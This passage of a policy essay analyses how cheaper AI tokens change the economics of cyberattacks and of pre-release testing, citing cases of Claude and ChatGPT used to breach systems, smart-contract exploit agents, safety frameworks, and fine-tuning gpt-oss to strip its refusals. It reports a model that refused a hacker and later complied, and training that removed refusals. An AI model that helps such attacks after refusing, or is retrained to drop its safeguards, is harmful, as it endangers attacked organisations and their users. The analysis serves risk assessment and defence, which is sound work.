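Cheaper tokens would have made little difference to the team. Exame's *Hackers indianos usaram o Claude para invadir o ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 failed over several sessions to write an exploit that worked with the usual protections on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of July 24, and the new model succeeded. TechRadar reports that it took a few hours, working against a local copy of the software. A 20-fold price cut on the older model would have saved the team at most $2,850 over the whole project, and any extra attempts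 made with that money might also have failed.

The researchers concluded that complexity had long protected software, and that AI is letting attackers replace some of the scarce expertise they need with computing power. They wrote that work that once took a well-funded team months can now take days. Their best evidence is that the agent started with almost no information about each new company and adapted the exploit within one or two days.

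But the team members were professionals who had spent months studying AI companies, knew which part of the software to look at, and could tell when the agent was making progress. One of them described the team to the Wall Street Journal as three guys with Claude and Codex subscriptions, while TechRadar, citing the same newspaper, says they used a special version of Claude that Anthropic offers to qualified security practitioners. An amateur with $3,000 would have had neither that access nor their judgment. The case is good evidence that a small skilled team can now do the work of a larger one, but weaker evidence about what people without skill can do.

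The researchers sent thousands of files and repeatedly crashed the companies' systems, but they knew of only one company, Shopify, that had detected them. Other companies may have noticed without telling them. Still, if a criminal could make that many attempts on live systems with so little detection, each attempt would carry a lower risk of being kicked out than a defender would hope.

*Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* reports the security company Gambit Security's findings on a real campaign that began in December and lasted around a month. The hacker used Claude to find weaknesses in government networks, write programs to exploit them, and automate data theft. The hacker also used ChatGPT for advice on moving through the networks. Claude refused at first but later complied. Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

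One person working for several weeks fits RAND's second level, but the list of targets looks more like the work of a team. Nobody can tell how much the models made up for the lack of a team without knowing how skilled the hacker was or how much the tokens cost. The models' refusals seem to have hindered the hacker more than the cost of the tokens did.

### When an attack pays for itself

For an attacker who wants profit, the budget matters less than the return. A campaign is worth paying for if

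value of a success > cost per success + other costs

Smart contracts offer the clearest test of whether money holds attackers back. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. Anyone can copy the blockchain and test an exploit on the copy, so attackers can check quickly and accurately whether it works. A working exploit gives them the money directly, which avoids most of the usual trouble of turning an intrusion into cash.

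Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built an agent that writes exploits for smart contracts and tests them on a copy of the blockchain. It succeeded on 17 of the 27 contracts in a benchmark of contracts that real attackers had robbed. Each run cost between $0.01 and $3.59, depending on the model.

They then estimated when continuously scanning new contracts would be profitable. If one contract in 1,000 has a usable flaw, an attacker breaks even when a flaw is worth about $6,000. A defender doing the same scanning breaks even at about $60,000, because a bounty pays only a fraction of the money at risk. If scanning is the only cost and becomes 13 times cheaper, the thresholds fall to about $460 and $4,600. The tenfold gap remains, so flaws worth between those two amounts would be profitable to exploit but not to find for a bounty.

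In a study published in December 2025, Anthropic used two AI models to search 2,849 recent smart contracts with no known thefts. Working in a simulation, each model found two new flaws, with exploits worth $3,694 in total. The search with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. On average, each exploit it found cost $1,738 and returned $1,847, for a profit of $109.

With a margin this thin, small changes in price have a large effect on profit. Halving the token bill would have raised the total profit from $218 to $1,956, about nine times as much. Premise 5 is close to literally true here, since a somewhat higher price would have made the search lose money, while a lower one makes it profitable enough to run as a business.

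Two successes are too few to estimate the break-even point precisely. The long-run rate on similar contracts could plausibly be anything from one success per 400 contracts to one per 12,000, so the cost per success might be anywhere from $500 to $14,000. Profits would also attract other searchers. Once several scan every new contract, only the first to find a flaw takes the money, and owners have more reason to scan their contracts before publishing them.

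Most attacks on ordinary companies lack these advantages. Tokens are a smaller part of the total cost, the payment is uncertain, and a person usually has to collect it. The smart-contract results are therefore closer to an upper bound on how much token prices matter to thieves than to a typical case.

People with the skill can also earn money from honest work. OpenAI paid the Hacktron team $6,500, more than twice the token bill for their whole project. However, it said the award covered only the flaw on its own side, and that its bounty rules had excluded the forum the team broke into first.

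### People who want harm at any price

Someone who wants to cause damage will keep going until their money runs out, even if the attack earns less than it costs. Suppose an attack that would shut down a small clinic's computers costs $20,000 in tokens and would bring in a $5,000 ransom. A gang that attacks for profit would leave it alone even if it had $1 million, while a person with a grudge and $20,000 in savings might go ahead.

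If the price falls 13-fold a year, the gang becomes interested after about six and a half months, when the attack starts to cost less than the ransom. A person with a grudge and only $1,000 has to wait 14 months to afford it. Falling prices thus bring in both kinds of attacker, and small victims are no longer protected by not being worth a criminal's time.

A person who wants only to cause harm also avoids several of the fixed costs. They have no ransom to collect or stolen data to sell, and the threat of prison may do little to deter them. They still need tokens, some equipment and the skill to direct the agent. Premise 5 is most plausible for this person, provided that a program can check the results and the model can supply most of the skill.

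It is least plausible when causing the harm requires a laboratory. In the earlier example of synthesis plans, trials made up about 99% of the cost of a success, so even a person willing to spend all their money would spend nearly all of it on trials.

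## Testing a model for the budgets attackers will have later

Developers and government institutes test models before release, and every test ends after some number of attempts or tokens. The result applies to an attacker who would stop at about the same point. Once prices fall, an attacker with the same money can buy more of either.

A forward-looking test would allow as many attempts as that later attacker could buy:

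test budget = attacker's budget today × (yearly price factor)ᵗ

The yearly price factor is the same as before, and *t* is the number of years people will use the model. The table applies this to an amateur with $1,000 and a model that people use for two years.

| Fall in price | Test budget | Attempts at $10 | Chance of seeing a success if one attempt in 1,000 works | Highest plausible success rate if every attempt fails |
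|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1 in 33 |
| 40% a year | $2,800 | 280 | 24% | 1 in 93 |
| 5-fold a year | $25,000 | 2,500 | 92% | 1 in 830 |
| 13-fold a year | $169,000 | 16,900 | Almost 100% | 1 in 5,600 |

Testers should spend their budget as a competent attacker would, which may mean longer runs or a better agent instead of more attempts. Wei and colleagues greatly improved their agent for less than $36.

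Even the larger budgets cover only one attacker's attempts. Suppose each of 100 amateurs has a 10% chance of success. About ten of them will succeed, but testers who spend one amateur's budget will see no success nine times out of ten. They would need about 28 times that budget for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

### Which price fall, and how many years

A government institute would want to know what $1,000 might buy an attacker from any company in two years. A $169,000 test of today's model gives an estimate, because the 13-fold rate assumes that the attacker keeps switching to cheaper models. The estimate holds only if those models are equally good at the attacker's task.

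A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what its own model will add, which depends on how fast the cost of running that model falls. If the cost falls by 7% a year, as the list prices of existing models do, the test budget would be only about $1,150. The rate for an open-weight model on private hardware is unknown, but if the cost halved every year, the budget would be $4,000.

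The number of years is also a guess, especially for an open-weight model, which nobody can retire. If prices fall 5-fold a year for five years, the formula gives a test budget of $3.1 million. But attackers would probably have moved long before then to a better model that cost no more to run, so two years seems a reasonable assumption for most open-weight models.

### Who could pay

These budgets are for one task. A set of 40 tasks would cost $1 million at the 5-fold rate and $6.8 million at the 13-fold rate. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars developing a model could afford either. A university or a small developer might be able to pay for one or two tasks, but not all 40.

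Testing would often cost less than the full budget, because testers can stop at the first confirmed success. If one attempt in 100 works, they will spend an average of $1,000 to get one. Reassuring results would cost the most, because testers spend the whole budget only on tasks that the model practically never completes.

A company that hosts its model can also spread the cost of testing over time. If the cost of running the model fell 5-fold a year, the company could spend $5,000 on each task now and another $5,000 a year later, and stay a year ahead of the attacker. It could also adjust the budget for the second test to reflect how much prices had actually changed. A developer planning to publish its model's weights would have to spend the full $25,000 per task before release.

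### Predicting a long test from a short one

Testers could save most of this money if a small test predicted the result of a large one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this for prompts, the texts that users send to a model. They wanted to use a test of 1,000 prompts or fewer to predict whether any of tens of thousands of prompts would get a model to explain how to make a dangerous substance.

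Because a small test may not produce any harmful answers to count, Jones and colleagues calculated how likely each prompt was to produce one. A model gives a probability to every token it might write next, so a developer can calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for the model to write it, even if that chance is one in a million.

Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest chances. If Q(n) is roughly the chance for the best of *n* prompts, the relationship they found amounts to

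−ln Q(n) ≈ A × n⁻ˢ

where *A* and *s* depend on the model and the behavior. They fitted this to the ten highest chances in the small test and extended the line. Suppose the best of 10 prompts works once in a million tries and the best of 100 works once in 10,000. The left side then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 1,000 will work about once in 460 tries and the best of 10,000 about once in 60.

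Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In 72% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true chance. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

The method is much harder to apply to agents. An agent can succeed in many ways, and each run depends on what its tools return, so there is no single text whose probability a developer could calculate. Testers would have to run the agent many times instead. Jones and colleagues tried repetition in a smaller experiment, where each answer cost very little. With an agent that costs $10 a run, testing 100 versions of the instructions 100 times each would cost $100,000, and a version that worked once in 1,000 runs would usually show no success in its 100.

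That experiment also counted an answer as useful if it contained a certain keyword, so it measured whether the model would answer but not whether the instructions would work. The forecasts do not cover attackers who change their prompts after seeing how the model responds.

Kazdan and colleagues can predict the results of many attempts at the same task from far fewer attempts, as long as every task has some chance of success. Predicting what longer runs would achieve is a different problem, because a run that is too short may never succeed. On AISI's network attack "The Last Ones", for example, runs of less than 30 million tokens would all have failed. Testers could count how many of the 32 steps each run completed, but progress on early steps may be a poor predictor of success on a hard one near the end.

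AISI is developing methods to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, which it lists as an open question. It now tests leading models at several budgets. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether extra tokens still let a model complete harder tasks. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cybersecurity task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to 14. But a budget large enough to show what a model does reliably may still be too small to reveal a success that comes once in 1,000 attempts.

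### How developers describe attackers

Developers' safety policies describe attackers mostly by skill. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, lists the abilities that would call for stronger protections. One threshold concerns help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns help for well-resourced teams that want to make new ones, and Anthropic gives the example of a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks.

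Anthropic includes cost in its threshold for automating AI research, but not in its weapons thresholds. One way to cross the research threshold is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive costs, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. A model could therefore cross it through a fall in price alone. If a model could do the work at 20 times the cost of the staff, and prices fell 13-fold a year, it would cross the threshold after about six and a half months.

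Anthropic also promises a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models. That schedule would let the company recheck old models at current prices, although the reports aren't required to include prices.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, and Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

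OpenAI considers cost earlier, when it decides which kinds of danger to track. One condition is that, without advanced AI, the harm would not be possible at that scale, by that type of attacker or for that cost. A large fall in the cost of an attack could therefore count as a new danger. The thresholds themselves do not specify a budget or a number of attempts. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

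OpenAI has recognized that repeated attempts matter. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports its concern that models able to work alone for longer could make brute-force attacks possible. OpenAI's best score on one hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. The company said it would plan and test as though each new model could reach a "high" level of cybersecurity risk. That plan doesn't account for attempts with an old model becoming cheaper.

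### OpenAI's test of its own open-weight model

OpenAI came closest to testing for an attacker's budget before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million of GPU time, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train a downloaded one further.

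The researchers then trained the model as the attacker would, using OpenAI's own methods. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals almost to zero without reducing its general ability. They also trained it on biology, with access to a web browser, and on 264 hacking-contest challenges.

In OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model beat o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. Training it to hack raised its scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. None of the models tested completed any of five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

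The attacker's $1 million paid for training, while the published hacking scores seem to be for just 12 attempts per challenge. But Wallace and colleagues also estimated what more attempts would achieve, using a version of the simple formula:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, where m = kᵅ

An α of 1 means the attempts are independent, and a lower α means they overlap, as in Levi's second model. The researchers estimated from this curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level set.

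They thought so many attempts might be feasible for well-resourced attackers working on private copies, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system. The point about live systems is sound, but "well-resourced" makes the attack sound more expensive than it is, at least for contest challenges. At 40 cents an attempt, roughly what such runs cost in Kassianik and colleagues' tests in 2026, 367 attempts would cost less than $150.

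The estimate of 367 is uncertain. The formula approaches 100% as attempts increase, so it assumes the model can eventually solve every challenge. The result also depends heavily on α at higher targets. Solving 95% of the set would take about 790 attempts if they were independent and about 1,700 if α were 0.5.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues had several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question and took the most common answer. More copies didn't help. Voting discards a correct answer that only one copy in 1,000 gives, so this result is weak evidence about an attacker who has a good way to check answers.

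### What a developer can do about a bad result

If a later test shows that a hosted model has become dangerous, the company can limit it or withdraw it. It can also choose its customers. OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026 and said in *Path to Astra* that the rating required stronger safeguards. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized hacking model, only to vetted customers. Such controls cost money, and Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

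A developer that publishes weights has to act before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but OpenAI's attempt had little visible effect. The company roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose data had not been cut in the same way. Wallace and colleagues expect developers to need new methods, such as ways to make a model resist harmful retraining.

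The developer could also host the model for a year or two and publish the weights after seeing how attackers used it and how far prices had fallen. That would delay benefits such as lower costs for users. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models.

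Cybernews also reports that Guillaume Princen of Anthropic said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", and that Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation replied that people can fix flaws in open models because everyone can see them. Gilbert's point applies to companies that want the model they use to be secure, but an attacker who is happy with the old copy has no reason to install the fix.

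### How much time holding back buys

If a rival will soon release an equally capable model, holding a model back gains only the months until that release. Anthropic partly accepts this objection. For models that can automate AI research, it commits to delay when it has a clear lead, but only while it believes the lead is significant.

The objection also affects how developers judge open-weight releases. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models because one more release adds little risk if an equally capable model is already available. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could raise open-weight models to High or Critical capability through small steps. If ten successive releases each raised some measure of ability by 5%, the total gain would be 63%.

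Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how long open-weight models take to catch up with a restricted one. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to about 50 organizations under a program called Project Glasswing, and Cheng and colleagues name the model's ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons. In November, a system built on the open-weight GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's total on ExploitGym, though under somewhat different conditions. The delay was about seven months on this one measure, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber ability.

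The delay may have been shorter for finding flaws. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that weaker models inside purpose-built systems have outperformed stronger ones, and Fort's cheap scan of FreeBSD suggests the same. But Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits.

Shared rules could make a delay last longer. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of ability, so that cautious companies don't lose business to careless ones. Such rules would have to cover the developers of open-weight models too, or attackers could download one of those models instead.

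### Buying the same attempts first

Seven months can help defenders a lot if they use the time to find the flaws that attackers would have found. They can buy the same attempts earlier, and once they fix a flaw, no attacker can use it against an updated system. Companies that sell closed software have the further advantage of its source code, which outsiders usually lack, but both sides can read the code of open-source programs such as Firefox and Linux.

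An attacker may need only one flaw, so defenders have to find nearly all of them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of finding any given one. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts would find about 63. If the program's maker first made 3,000 attempts and fixed everything it found, about five flaws would remain, and the attacker's 1,000 attempts would still have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the maker made 10,000 attempts, that chance would fall to 0.3%.

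So a defender who spends three times as much as an attacker who needs only one flaw gains little, but one who spends ten times as much is almost safe. At $20 an attempt, about what Anthropic paid in its OpenBSD search, 10,000 attempts would cost $200,000. A large software company could easily pay that, but most volunteer projects could not. The calculation also assumes both sides use the same model. Kim and colleagues found that models often miss flaws that other models find, so a defender should divide the attempts among several models.

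Early results suggest that these searches work. According to CNA, OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. The model also helped them write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings to the Linux maintainers with proposed fixes, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes for Firefox.

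### Why fixes may come too late

Somebody has to check, test and release every fix. If each of the 304 Linux findings took one maintainer two working days, the work would take more than two years. Several people can share it, and the proposed fixes should speed it up, but cheaper tokens increase the number of reports without adding maintainers to handle them.

False alarms add to the workload. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie point out that Anthropic published how often contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings (89% of 198 cases), but not how often the model's unfiltered reports were wrong.

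Attackers can also learn where a flaw was from its published fix, which is how GLM-5.3 could write its $1,000 Firefox exploits. Users are therefore at risk until they install the fix, even if defenders found the flaw first, and the risk grows as attempts get cheaper.

The time machines take to install a fix varies widely. Suppose a million machines have a flaw and the maker releases a fix on the first day of a seven-month lead. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines install it each month, about 8,000 will still be vulnerable when the lead ends, but if half install it each year, about 667,000 will be.

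Some software may not be searched. Schneier and Lie approve of letting the largest software makers fix their products first, but worry about medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' systems. Models probably know this software less well, so a search without expert guidance may find little. An attacker who knows the field could make up for that, but the 50 chosen organizations may not have anyone who can. Schneier and Lie want academic researchers and specialists in these fields to have access too.

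AISI advises organizations to install security updates regularly, control access to their systems and keep comprehensive logs. The advice about updates is useless for a device whose manufacturer no longer issues them. Its owner has to replace it or take it off the network, and may need longer than seven months to do either.
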